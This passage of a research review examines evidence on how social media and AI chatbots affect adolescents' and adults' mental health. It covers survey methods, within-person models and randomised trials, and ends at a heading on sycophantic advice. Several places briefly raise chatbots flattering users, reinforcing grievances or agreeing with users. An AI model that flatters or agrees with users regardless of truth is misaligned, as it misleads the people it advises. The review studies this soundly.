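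The disagreement about controls is the hardest to resolve. Orben's controls for the British survey included how close adolescents felt to their parents. If an unhappy home leads a girl to use Instagram, closeness to her parents is a confounder, and researchers should adjust for it. But if Instagram causes arguments with her parents that make her miserable, adjusting for closeness would remove part of Instagram's effect. Researchers can't tell which came first from a survey she answers only once.

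Taking the median estimate across specifications doesn't solve this problem. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, simulated a treatment that had no effect, along with one confounder. Adjusting for the confounder gives the correct estimate, 0, and leaving it out gives 1. The median is therefore about 0.5, and the method wrongly detected an effect in all 100 simulations.

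A median can also hide real differences. Semken and Rossell reanalysed the British survey and compared adolescents who used social media for at least seven hours a day with those who used none. The heavy users had 2.7 times the non-users' odds of depressive symptoms according to the adolescents' own answers, but only half the odds of serious difficulties according to their parents' answers. Perhaps the parents missed their children's distress. Or, as Orben suggests, something else may influence both answers when the same person reports technology use and well-being. For example, a girl in a bad mood might overstate both her hours online and her unhappiness.

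Researchers studying AI advisors could avoid much of this argument by choosing one main measure of use, one main outcome and a set of controls before they see the data. They should measure the controls before participants start using AI, because AI use could affect later measurements. They should also analyse homework help separately from advice about a break-up, since the two could have opposite effects.

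### When does a small average matter?

Orben concluded that effects this small probably don't justify a change in policy. The main reply is that a small average effect can still harm many people. Suppose 10% of adolescents score above the cut-off for serious depressive symptoms, and social media raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, 11.9% will then be above the cut-off. Among a million adolescents, that is about 19,000 more, although a teacher would not notice the change in a class of 30.

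The same data can also look alarming or trivial depending on how researchers express the result. In one of the American surveys, Orben found that electronic device use typically explained about 0.5% of the variation in well-being. In the same survey, Semken and Rossell found that students who used devices for at least five hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with students who didn't use them. If 15% of the non-users had had such thoughts, about 25% of the heaviest users would have had them. Neither result shows that device use was the cause, and the two are compatible because the odds compare only the heaviest users with non-users, while the variation explained covers all the students.

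A small average effect could also come from a large effect on a few people. An average of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that 5% of adolescents are worse off by a full standard deviation and the rest are unaffected. An age limit for everyone makes more sense in the first case, and finding and helping the vulnerable few in the second.

Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have tried to tell these cases apart by estimating an effect for each adolescent. In one of their studies, described by Colasante and colleagues, 13- to 15-year-olds answered questions six times a day for three weeks. Browsing social media was linked to lower well-being in 20% of them. Only one of the 387 adolescents in the data fitted both parts of a popular theory, that browsing makes adolescents feel worse and posting makes them feel better.

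Counting the adolescents who seem badly affected can mislead because each person's estimate contains error, so we can't conclude that exactly a fifth of adolescents are vulnerable. Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *How should we investigate variation*, argue that researchers should estimate how effects vary in the whole population, rather than describe the individuals who took part. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 7% of adolescents then have an effect worse than −0.2. If the estimates also have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 14% of them will be worse than −0.2, so a simple count would give about twice the true number.

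Before a study of AI advisors begins, researchers should say how small an effect would still matter and which adolescents they expect to be most affected, such as those with few friends. If they estimate the effect on each adolescent, they should check whether the same adolescents are affected again a few months later.

### Do within-person models discard the harm?

The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers argued in 2024 that young people with mental health problems use social media more, or differently, and that this explains the associations seen over time. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review on the website After Babel, defends Haidt's view and criticises three studies that Odgers cited. In one of them, Heffer and colleagues surveyed 597 Canadian elementary school students twice, a year apart. Depression predicted girls' later social media use (0.131),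 but social media use did not significantly predict later depression in either sex. The estimate for this second association in boys was 0.145, though, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.288, and the review reasonably objects to treating that as evidence of no effect.

The review prefers newer studies that use within-person models, such as the American one by Nagata and colleagues. But these models have a drawback for Haidt's side too, because they remove every stable difference between people, including any that social media has caused. Suppose Daniel gets a phone at 10 and soon spends four hours a day on TikTok, which lowers his mood by two points for as long as he keeps it up. If the surveys start when he is 12, he will report the same hours and the same low mood every year. The model will treat both as normal for him, so there will be no deviations from which to estimate an effect.

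Defenders of the model can reply that Daniel's parents may have divorced when he was 10, which could have produced the same answers. So in the English #BeeWell study, the link between girls' usual social media use and their usual symptoms could reflect confounders, lasting harm or both, and the absence of a within-person effect doesn't show which.

Some researchers keep the stable differences between adolescents in their analysis and adjust for earlier mental health instead. The After Babel review describes a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which Riehm and colleagues tested whether social media use in the second survey predicted problems in the third, after allowing for mental health in the first. Adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had 1.6 times the risk of problems such as anxiety and depression, compared with those who used none (95% confidence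 interval 1.11 to 2.31). Researchers using this method could detect harm like Daniel's, but they could also mistake the effect of an unmeasured divorce for harm from social media.

The time between surveys also matters. Colasante and colleagues argue that gaps of months or years don't fit the usual theories, which concern how people feel during or soon after using social media. Longer gaps also leave more time for other events to affect the results. Orben's *Improving Data* reports small effects in both directions for girls and few for boys when surveys are a year apart. *Dynamics of adolescents’ smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* reports that smartphones had positive but short-lived effects on well-being.

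AI advice could even seem helpful or harmful depending on the time between surveys. Suppose a chatbot comforts Maya after a quarrel with a friend. She feels better for two days, so she never talks to her friend about it, and two months later she is lonelier. A daily survey would show a benefit, a survey every two months would show harm, and a yearly one might show neither. This is another reason to combine daily questions with surveys months apart. Researchers should also start before most participants use AI regularly, perhaps at age 10 or 11, to see what each child was like beforehand.

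### Hours, diaries and logs

Most of the evidence relies on adolescents' own estimates of how long they spend online. Orben and Przybylski compared such estimates with time-use diaries, in which adolescents record their activities during the day, and found that the two agreed poorly. They found no meaningful link between well-being and the screen time recorded in diaries. According to Orben's *Discussion*, the estimates had the most negative links with well-being.

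Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, replied that in the main diary dataset, twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed. They objected that Orben and Przybylski had relied on a linear correlation, which can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. The Melbourne study described earlier gives this objection some support, because almost all of the extra risk appeared above two hours a day, and a straight line would spread it evenly over all the hours.

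Poor estimates of time spent on social media can make its effect look smaller or larger than it is. If random error accounts for half the variation in reported hours, a true correlation of 0.14 will appear as about 0.10. But if unhappy adolescents overestimate their hours because they feel they have wasted the evening, the error could create a correlation where there is no effect. We therefore can't assume that better measurement would favor either side.

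Phone logs measure hours more accurately but reveal little about content. Forty minutes of watching dieting videos can look identical to 40 minutes of planning a party. The After Babel review criticises the Finnish study by Puukko and colleagues for asking about chatting, sharing pictures and following friends rather than total time. It compares this to testing whether sugar is unhealthy by studying people who eat fruit. But measuring total time has a similar problem, because a study that counts fruit and sweets together won't show which is harmful.

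For AI advisors, content probably matters more than time spent. Ten minutes of an AI telling a girl she was right about a quarrel could affect her more than an hour of French practice. With participants' consent, researchers could record the topic of each conversation, whether the AI agreed with the user, and whether it suggested talking to someone. They would still need a short questionnaire, because one app's logs don't show what participants asked another.

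### What happens when people cut back?

Experiments avoid most of these problems by assigning some people to use social media less. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of such experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed very short experiments with longer ones. Someone who gives up Instagram for a day may mostly miss it, and any benefit may take a week or more to appear. When they grouped the experiments by length, using social media less seemed to improve mental health in the longer ones.

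*A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* criticises the statistics in this reanalysis, particularly its unweighted average. Suppose one experiment with 50 people finds a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, and another with 1,000 people finds 0.05. The unweighted average is 0.275, but weighting the experiments by size gives about 0.07. The critic did not conclude that cutting back on social media has no effect, and he rejected a note on Twitter that attributed this view to him. It is reasonable to ask whether longer experiments find larger benefits, but this reanalysis couldn't settle the question.

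Larger experiments have found small benefits. Before the 2020 American election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran two deactivation experiments, in which some existing users stop using a technology for a set time. Compared with adults who deactivated for only one week, those who deactivated for six weeks improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations in the Facebook experiment and 0.04 in the Instagram experiment.

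Other experiments have failed partly because people don't cut back much. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Bradley, Howard and colleagues with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, which involved 644 people under 30, some participants were supposed to limit their main social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. They had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, and phone records showed they cut this by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Their mental health did not improve. An influential 2018 experiment found that limits reduced loneliness, but its students had started at only about an hour a day.

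These experiments measured the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. That is the right figure for deciding whether to tell young adults to cut back, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if they actually cut back. Suppose that cutting 150 minutes a day would improve mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and that smaller cuts have proportionally smaller effects. A 20-minute cut would then improve mood by less than 0.03 standard deviations, far too little to detect with a few hundred people.

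Nearly all of this evidence concerns adults. Orben said in the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* that she knew of no high-quality study that had substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s. The British government has tried restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day, but Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) is a qualitative study of the teenagers' experiences and doesn't estimate effects. Trials of AI advisors should include adolescents from the start and log how much advice each group gets. Without that log, a finding of no effect could mean that both groups kept asking chatbots.

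### When the whole year group logs off

Even if everyone complied, an experiment on individuals could miss effects on a peer group. Suppose the girls in a year group all use Snapchat and average 6 out of 10 for happiness. One girl quits for an experiment, and her happiness falls from 6 to 5.5 because her friends still make their plans there. If they all quit, they would make plans at lunch instead and average 7. The experiment would show that quitting lowers happiness by half a point, although quitting together would raise it by a whole point.

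Comparing heavy and light users can miss harm that social media does to both groups. If social media has replaced parties, a boy who has never had an account has no parties to go to either. He may be as lonely as his classmates who use social media, and the comparison would then suggest that it has done no harm. Haidt uses this argument to explain why studies of individuals may underestimate the damage.

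Sceptics can fairly answer that it is also easy to imagine an effect that studies of individuals can't detect. The effect on the group could go the other way, for example if pupils with few friends at school lost their online friends. Researchers can test this by randomising whole groups, such as classes or year groups, and comparing their averages.

AI advisors could affect adolescents who never use them. If Maya's friends take their troubles to chatbots, they may confide in her less, and she may get less practice at giving advice. If they also get chatbots to write their apologies, she may find it harder to tell whether they are sorry. A trial that gave an AI advisor to half of Maya's class and compared the two halves would miss much of this, because these changes would affect students in both halves.

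### The IRL trial in Bradford

The IRL ("in real life") trial in Bradford, England, randomises whole year groups. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), it aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools. For six weeks, a phone app will limit social media to one hour a day and block it from 9 pm to 7 am for half of the 30 to 36 year groups. The other half will have a version of the app that only records use. Every school will have year groups of both kinds, so differences between schools shouldn't distort the result.

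The main outcome is the pupils' own rating of their anxiety after six weeks. The researchers will also measure depression, well-being, sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family. The limits cover TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and four other platforms, but not WhatsApp, because many families rely on it.

The trial has no results yet. Enrolment can continue until the end of March 2027, and Lightfoot and Lewer expect results that spring or summer (*Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, 2026).

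The trial should provide much better evidence on whether reducing social media use lowers anxiety in this age group. Because the year groups are assigned at random, researchers will not need to argue about controls or within-person models to interpret the main result. The app will show how far use fell. Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* says the team is especially interested in pupils who are already anxious. The results for these pupils may help to show whether a small average effect hides a larger effect on them.

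Other disputes will probably continue. If anxiety falls, the trial won't show whether the daily limit or the night-time block was responsible, since every restricted pupil gets both. Pupils will know whether their phones are restricted, and those who expect to feel better may report less anxiety. If anxiety doesn't fall, Haidt's side could say that an hour a day is still too much or that six weeks is too short to undo years of use. The trial also can't separate the benefit of using social media less from the benefit of having friends who use it less, because it has no year groups in which only some pupils face limits.

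It also cannot show what would happen if a whole generation used social media less, because the pupils' older siblings and friends at other schools will keep using it as before. The planned British ban for under-16s would be closer to such a change. A study of the ban's effects will involve more than 300,000 young people, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh youngsters to take part in study of under-16s social media ban* (2026).

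A trial of AI advisors could copy the Bradford design and add the missing groups. With 30 year groups, for example, researchers could give an advisor to every pupil in ten, to a random half of the pupils in another ten, and to nobody in the rest. Comparing pupils with and without an advisor in the mixed year groups would show the effect of having one when some classmates don't. Comparing pupils without an advisor in the mixed year groups with pupils in the year groups that got none would show how classmates' use affects pupils who don't have one. The researchers would also need to measure outcomes that the Bradford trial doesn't, such as whether pupils can spot bad advice and whom they last asked for help.

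## What have studies that follow chatbot users found?

The review by Nagata and colleagues describes only one study of depression and anxiety that followed adolescents who use AI. That study, from China, suggests that distress leads adolescents to depend on AI, not the reverse. Studies of adult chatbot users have lasted longer, with mixed results. All this research tracked mood, loneliness or well-being, and none of it measured autonomy or belief formation, so it is mainly useful to a study of AI advisors for its methods and mistakes.

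### Depression, anxiety and AI dependence in China

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents in the spring of 2022 and surveyed 3,843 of them again that autumn. Their average age was 13. Both surveys measured depression, anxiety and "AI dependence". The dependence measure used five statements adapted from smartphone-addiction questionnaires, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". The share who scored above the researchers' cut-off for dependence rose from 17% to 24%.

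Huang and colleagues found that adolescents with more symptoms of depression or anxiety in spring tended to be more dependent on AI in autumn, even after allowing for their dependence in spring (β = 0.104 for depression and 0.078 for anxiety). Dependence in spring hardly predicted depression or anxiety in autumn (β = 0.018 for both). The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.045 for these last two estimates, so if the model is right, any harm from dependence over those months was very small. Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now.

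It is unclear what kind of AI the students had in mind. The questionnaire's definition of AI includes ChatGPT as an example, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months after the first survey. The published paper may give the wrong dates or the wrong definition. If the dates are right, most students were probably thinking of voice assistants such as Siri and Xiaoai, which in 2022 could do simple tasks like setting an alarm but were little help with personal problems like a quarrel.

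The dependence scale is also a problem. An anxious girl may agree that she feels "anxious and upset" without AI partly because she feels that way about many things. The scale would then partly measure her anxiety, so anxiety would seem to predict dependence.

### What can two surveys show?

With two surveys, researchers can check whether depressed students become more dependent on AI than other students who started out equally dependent. But they can't use the within-person model described earlier, which needs at least three, so Huang and colleagues used the older cross-lagged panel model.

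The older model can show an effect in one direction even when neither depression nor dependence affects the other. Suppose students have stable tendencies toward depression and toward reliance on AI, and these tendencies correlate at 0.3. Depression scores from spring and autumn correlate at 0.8, but dependence scores correlate at only 0.4, perhaps because students answer unfamiliar questions about AI less consistently. The model would then give 0.10 for depression predicting later dependence and 0.03 for the reverse.

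Those invented figures produce results much like the real ones. A single spring score is a poor guide to how much a student usually relies on AI, so knowing that the student is depressed improves the prediction of later reliance. Knowing about AI dependence adds little to the prediction of later depression, because one depression score is already a good guide to the next. Huang and colleagues may still be right that distress comes first, but their results don't establish it.

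Newer research on adolescents hasn't followed users over time. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, an October 2026 study of adolescents, surveyed each participant only once and had no record of how much they used AI in general. Some studies compare long-standing users with others, but *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that years of experience with a chatbot don't make a study longitudinal. A boy who has used Replika for three years but answers one survey has given researchers only one measurement.

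### Does social chatbot use make adults lonelier?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), their average age was 40, and they could answer four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, 26 to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes. All four surveys were completed by 979 of the 2,149 participants.

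Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that more social use predicted more isolation four months after that. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

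Dunn thinks the results for the two measures differ because social connection is closer to a person's stable self-image. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says she would not expect chatbots to reshape that, but would expect subtler changes in how isolated a person feels. This is plausible, but the isolation result could also be a fluke. If chatbots affected neither outcome and the two tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be nearly 10%, compared with 5% for a single test. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

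One strength of the study is its questions about events that might make people both lonelier and keener on chatbots, such as a breakup or a move. Breakups tended to lower social connection four months later but did not predict more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. The questions would not have covered slower changes, such as gradually losing touch with an old friend.

The main limitation for research on AI advisors is that "social purposes" included both asking for advice on life decisions and chatting for company. A man who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could give the same answer as one who talked to it every night because he was lonely. The study therefore can't show whether advice had any effect of its own.

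### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, aged 18 to 90, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how free they felt to disclose personal things. They scored well-being as the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction and loneliness.

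Use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04, depending on the kind of use. Zhang and colleagues did find small indirect associations, which they calculated by multiplying the steps along a path:

- **Continued use:** people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (0.42), and intensive users at that point had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). The indirect association is 0.42 × −0.08 = −0.03.
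- **Less contact with people:** intensive users in the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). The indirect association is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02.

The second path fits the idea of displacement. According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link with well-being, but this seems too strong. An association of −0.06 remained after accounting for contact, so contact explains only about 30% of the total. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

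A more serious problem is timing. Both paths depend on chatbot use and well-being in the second survey, which was also the only one to ask about in-person contact, covering the past week. Suppose a woman loses her job in March. She feels low, sees fewer people and spends her evenings on Character.AI. If she takes the second survey in April, her answers will look like evidence of displacement, although the chatbot caused neither her low mood nor her reduced contact with people.

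Zhang and colleagues tried to check the timing by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys as a blend of their first and second answers. The association between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as the blend gave more weight to the first answer. We would expect this pattern if chatbots have a short-lived effect, but also if people use chatbots more when they already feel bad.

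The result for companionship varied slightly with how this use was measured. When participants reported it themselves, the indirect association through continued use was −0.01 and not distinguishable from zero. When an AI model classified participants' written descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, the association was −0.02 and just significant. These estimates are too close to support different conclusions.

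The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't show that users became less satisfied, because many of the more satisfied ones had dropped out.

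To correct for these losses, Zhang and colleagues estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted the results for it. They relied partly on how many tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. This works best if the number of tasks is otherwise unrelated to well-being or time spent with others, but people who do a lot of paid surveys may well spend more time at home alone. Among those who returned, the people with the lowest estimated chance of returning reported more in-person contact. Those who dropped out may therefore have had busier social lives than those who stayed, and the study can't show whether chatbots affected them in the same way.

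### What should researchers record besides minutes?

A study that recorded only minutes of use could not distinguish between two people who each spent 20 minutes a day with the same chatbot, even if they used it differently.

| | Maya | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 20 | 20 |
| Purpose | Deciding what to do | Understanding homework |
| Topic | A quarrel with a friend | Quadratic equations |
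| Disclosure | Things she has told nobody else | Nothing personal |
| Memory | The chatbot refers to earlier quarrels | Each chat starts afresh |
| Advice followed | She sends the message it wrote | He redoes the problem himself |

Purpose is probably the most important of these. Nagata and colleagues report that the links between AI use and poor mental health are strongest when people use AI to meet social or emotional needs. Using AI to learn or look things up is generally unrelated to poor mental health, or is linked to better mental health. In the Chinese study, adolescents who used AI in spring to escape their problems or avoid being alone were more dependent on it in autumn, while those who used it for information or fun were not.

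A dependence score can obscure such differences. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times. The hypothesis was that more dependent students would avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings more, and so be more anxious. Instead, they avoided them less. One possible reason is that students who were using AI to get on with difficult work scored high on the dependence scale.

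Studies need to ask about topic and purpose separately because a teenager can bring the same quarrel to a chatbot for comfort, for a verdict or for help with an apology. They also need more than a rating to measure disclosure. Zhang and colleagues asked whether people found it easier to open up to a chatbot, which shows how willing they felt but not what they revealed. It would be more useful to ask whether users had told any person what they told the chatbot.

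A chatbot's memory could change how its advice affects users over several months. A chatbot that remembers Maya's last three quarrels might identify a pattern and help her deal with it, or it might keep repeating her first description of a friend as selfish. Researchers should record whether memory was on and which version of the chatbot people used. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's update records, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbots had changed during the study.

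Finding out whether people followed the advice is hardest, because the chat usually doesn't show what they did next. Researchers could ask teenagers what they plan to do just before they consult the chatbot, then ask a few days later what they did. Suppose the chatbot advises ten teenagers to apologise and eight do. If seven of those eight had already planned to, the advice may have changed only one person's behaviour.

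*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends measuring chatbot use often and in detail among teenagers at risk of suicide, and recording whether they receive treatment.

### Recording what children type

Researchers can avoid some errors of memory by recording conversations directly. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app whose optional keyboard captured the text on the children's devices. An AI model sorted the text into 11 themes, one day and one app at a time. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders.

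The children used AI as a tool, for example to answer questions or edit writing, on 62% of the days recorded for each app. They sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness on only 3% of those days, but 12% of the children did so at least once. They also practised for real conversations on 3% of the days, and 15% of the children did this at least once. The same behaviour can therefore look rare or fairly common, depending on whether researchers count days or children.

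The themes were not designed to measure advice. "Which college should I apply to?" and a request for a story about dragons would probably both count as using AI as a tool. Researchers studying advisors would need to separate such requests and also look at the chatbot's replies. Aura's keyboard captured only what the children typed, so Maheux and colleagues couldn't see whether a chatbot had flattered a child, challenged her or suggested that she talk to her mother.

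The typing record left out voice conversations, websites, and chatbots inside apps such as Snapchat. Children could also stop using the keyboard at any time, so a gap in the data might mean that a child had stopped using AI or that the keyboard had stopped recording. If a child switched keyboards whenever she wanted to discuss something private, the log would show a drop in her requests for advice even as they increased. A recording app could reduce this problem by logging when someone pauses it, without recording what they do during the pause.

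The study didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether any of these conversations helped or harmed the children. The Aura researchers are running a prospective study, TECHWISE, which could help answer that question.

Direct recording intrudes heavily on privacy. The parents had accepted terms that allowed research on data stripped of identifying details, and an ethics board waived consent for this analysis. Maheux and colleagues excluded direct identifiers and published invented examples instead of real messages. Still, a girl who writes that she can't talk to her parents may not expect researchers to analyse her message, and the friend she mentions has not consented. Children who know a monitoring app is on their phone may also hold back, which would make the data less accurate. Six of the nine authors work for Aura, so independent researchers should check whether the method works as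 well elsewhere.

Researchers studying AI advisors could ask for the teenager's agreement as well as a parent's, and promise that parents won't see the conversations except in an emergency. Software on the phone could label each conversation by purpose and topic, note whether the chatbot agreed with the user, and send the researchers only the labels. This would protect privacy much better than collecting full conversations, but nobody could check the labels against the original text. Researchers could ask a small group of volunteers to share full conversations to estimate how often the software makes mistakes.

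## What have randomised experiments with chatbots found?

Even a careful cohort study can't fully separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people use them. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning chatbot use at random. Several teams have now done so, mostly with adults and for between five days and six weeks.

What researchers can learn depends on what they randomise. Some give a chatbot to one group and not to another, which shows the effect of starting to use one. Others give everybody a chatbot but vary how it behaves, which shows whether the design matters but not whether people would be better off without it. Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it, but stopping doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect to starting. A woman who has taken her problems to ChatGPT for two years may have lost the habit of asking her sister, and two weeks without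 ChatGPT may not restore it.

### Giving people a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging to a community. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, because with about 90 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.3 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

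Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more. The score measured how large the effect was, but not whether it was good or bad, so a man who thought Replika had ruined his friendships would get the same score as one who thought it had rescued them. The researchers also couldn't assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who did tended to want company more in the first place.

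Guingrich and Graziano also mention a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which the control group went on using AI and the internet as usual. Comparing against usual use is closer to real life than comparing against word games, but it probably makes any effect harder to detect, because some of the control group will be talking to chatbots too.

A much larger trial with a similar comparison found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, those asked to talk to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial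 had 12,365 participants. The group asked to talk to AI also spent less time in person with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant.

A trial of this size can detect very small effects. In the registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The rise in loneliness could therefore be real but too small for most participants to notice.

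The cause of the rise is also unclear. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which would make people less inclined to go out or call somebody. But thinking about personal problems every day might have the same effect without AI, and the control group had no equivalent task, such as keeping a diary. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't tell whether people asked for advice or whether the AI flattered them.

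UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot was no better than the journal, but there was no sign that it was worse.

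Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* describes other experiments, by De Freitas and colleagues, in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. A further experiment had similar results with daily conversations for a week. These findings are compatible with the French result, since people could feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier after a month of seeing their friends less.

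The most encouraging result comes from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish. Students with and without the app became less lonely over the semester, but those with it improved faster. By the sixth week, they also felt more positive emotion than those without it (d = 0.33). The researchers suspect that the app helped partly because it encouraged students to do things with or for other people, such as expressing gratitude. If they are right, a chatbot that encourages people to see their friends could have the opposite effect to one that replaces them, and a trial that only compared AI with no AI would average the two effects.

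### Changing how the chatbot behaves

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, whose average age was 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

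*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version of the paper had reported that people who used either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text.

The first version compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This undermined the randomisation, because the assigned mode affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2.

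Suppose that voice has no effect on loneliness but adds two minutes a day to everyone's use, and that people who become lonelier during the month talk for two minutes a day longer than those who don't. The table shows how long each person would talk per day.

| | Became lonelier | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Voice | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |

Among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users have become lonelier and none of the voice users have. Voice would seem to prevent loneliness, even though it has no effect on it.

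Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they were at the start. The researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, so this result has the same weakness as a cohort study. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how a month without one would have affected them.

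Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with users. This had some effect on users' attachment to the chatbot. Letting the chatbot use earlier conversations made users more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social or emotional health.

In a five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and a third had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, but these ratings rose about equally fast with all three versions. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation.

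However, everyone in the trial was assigned the same number of conversations, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed with fewer or none. The analysis also left out people who missed a session, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

The trial's most worrying result is that after five days, people who had used the chatbot with memory or the one without personalisation reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Again, there was no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the chatbots caused this. The comparison between versions is more reliable. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary ended up more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot had no personalisation, by 0.30 points. For friends, the difference was 0.25 points and not statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working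 from a file of facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. This is a guess, but if it is right, memory and a questionnaire summary could affect help-seeking differently.

The trial also tested overreliance by having the AI suggest new uses for a household object. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted more of the plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot was not personalised, but not significantly more of the impossible ones. Memory may therefore have made people more receptive to advice without making them noticeably worse at rejecting nonsense. The analysis was exploratory and made no correction for the number of tests, so the result may be due to chance.

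There is other evidence that adults don't follow AI advice blindly. Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people often reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. This would show poor judgment only if the advice was bad.

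### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

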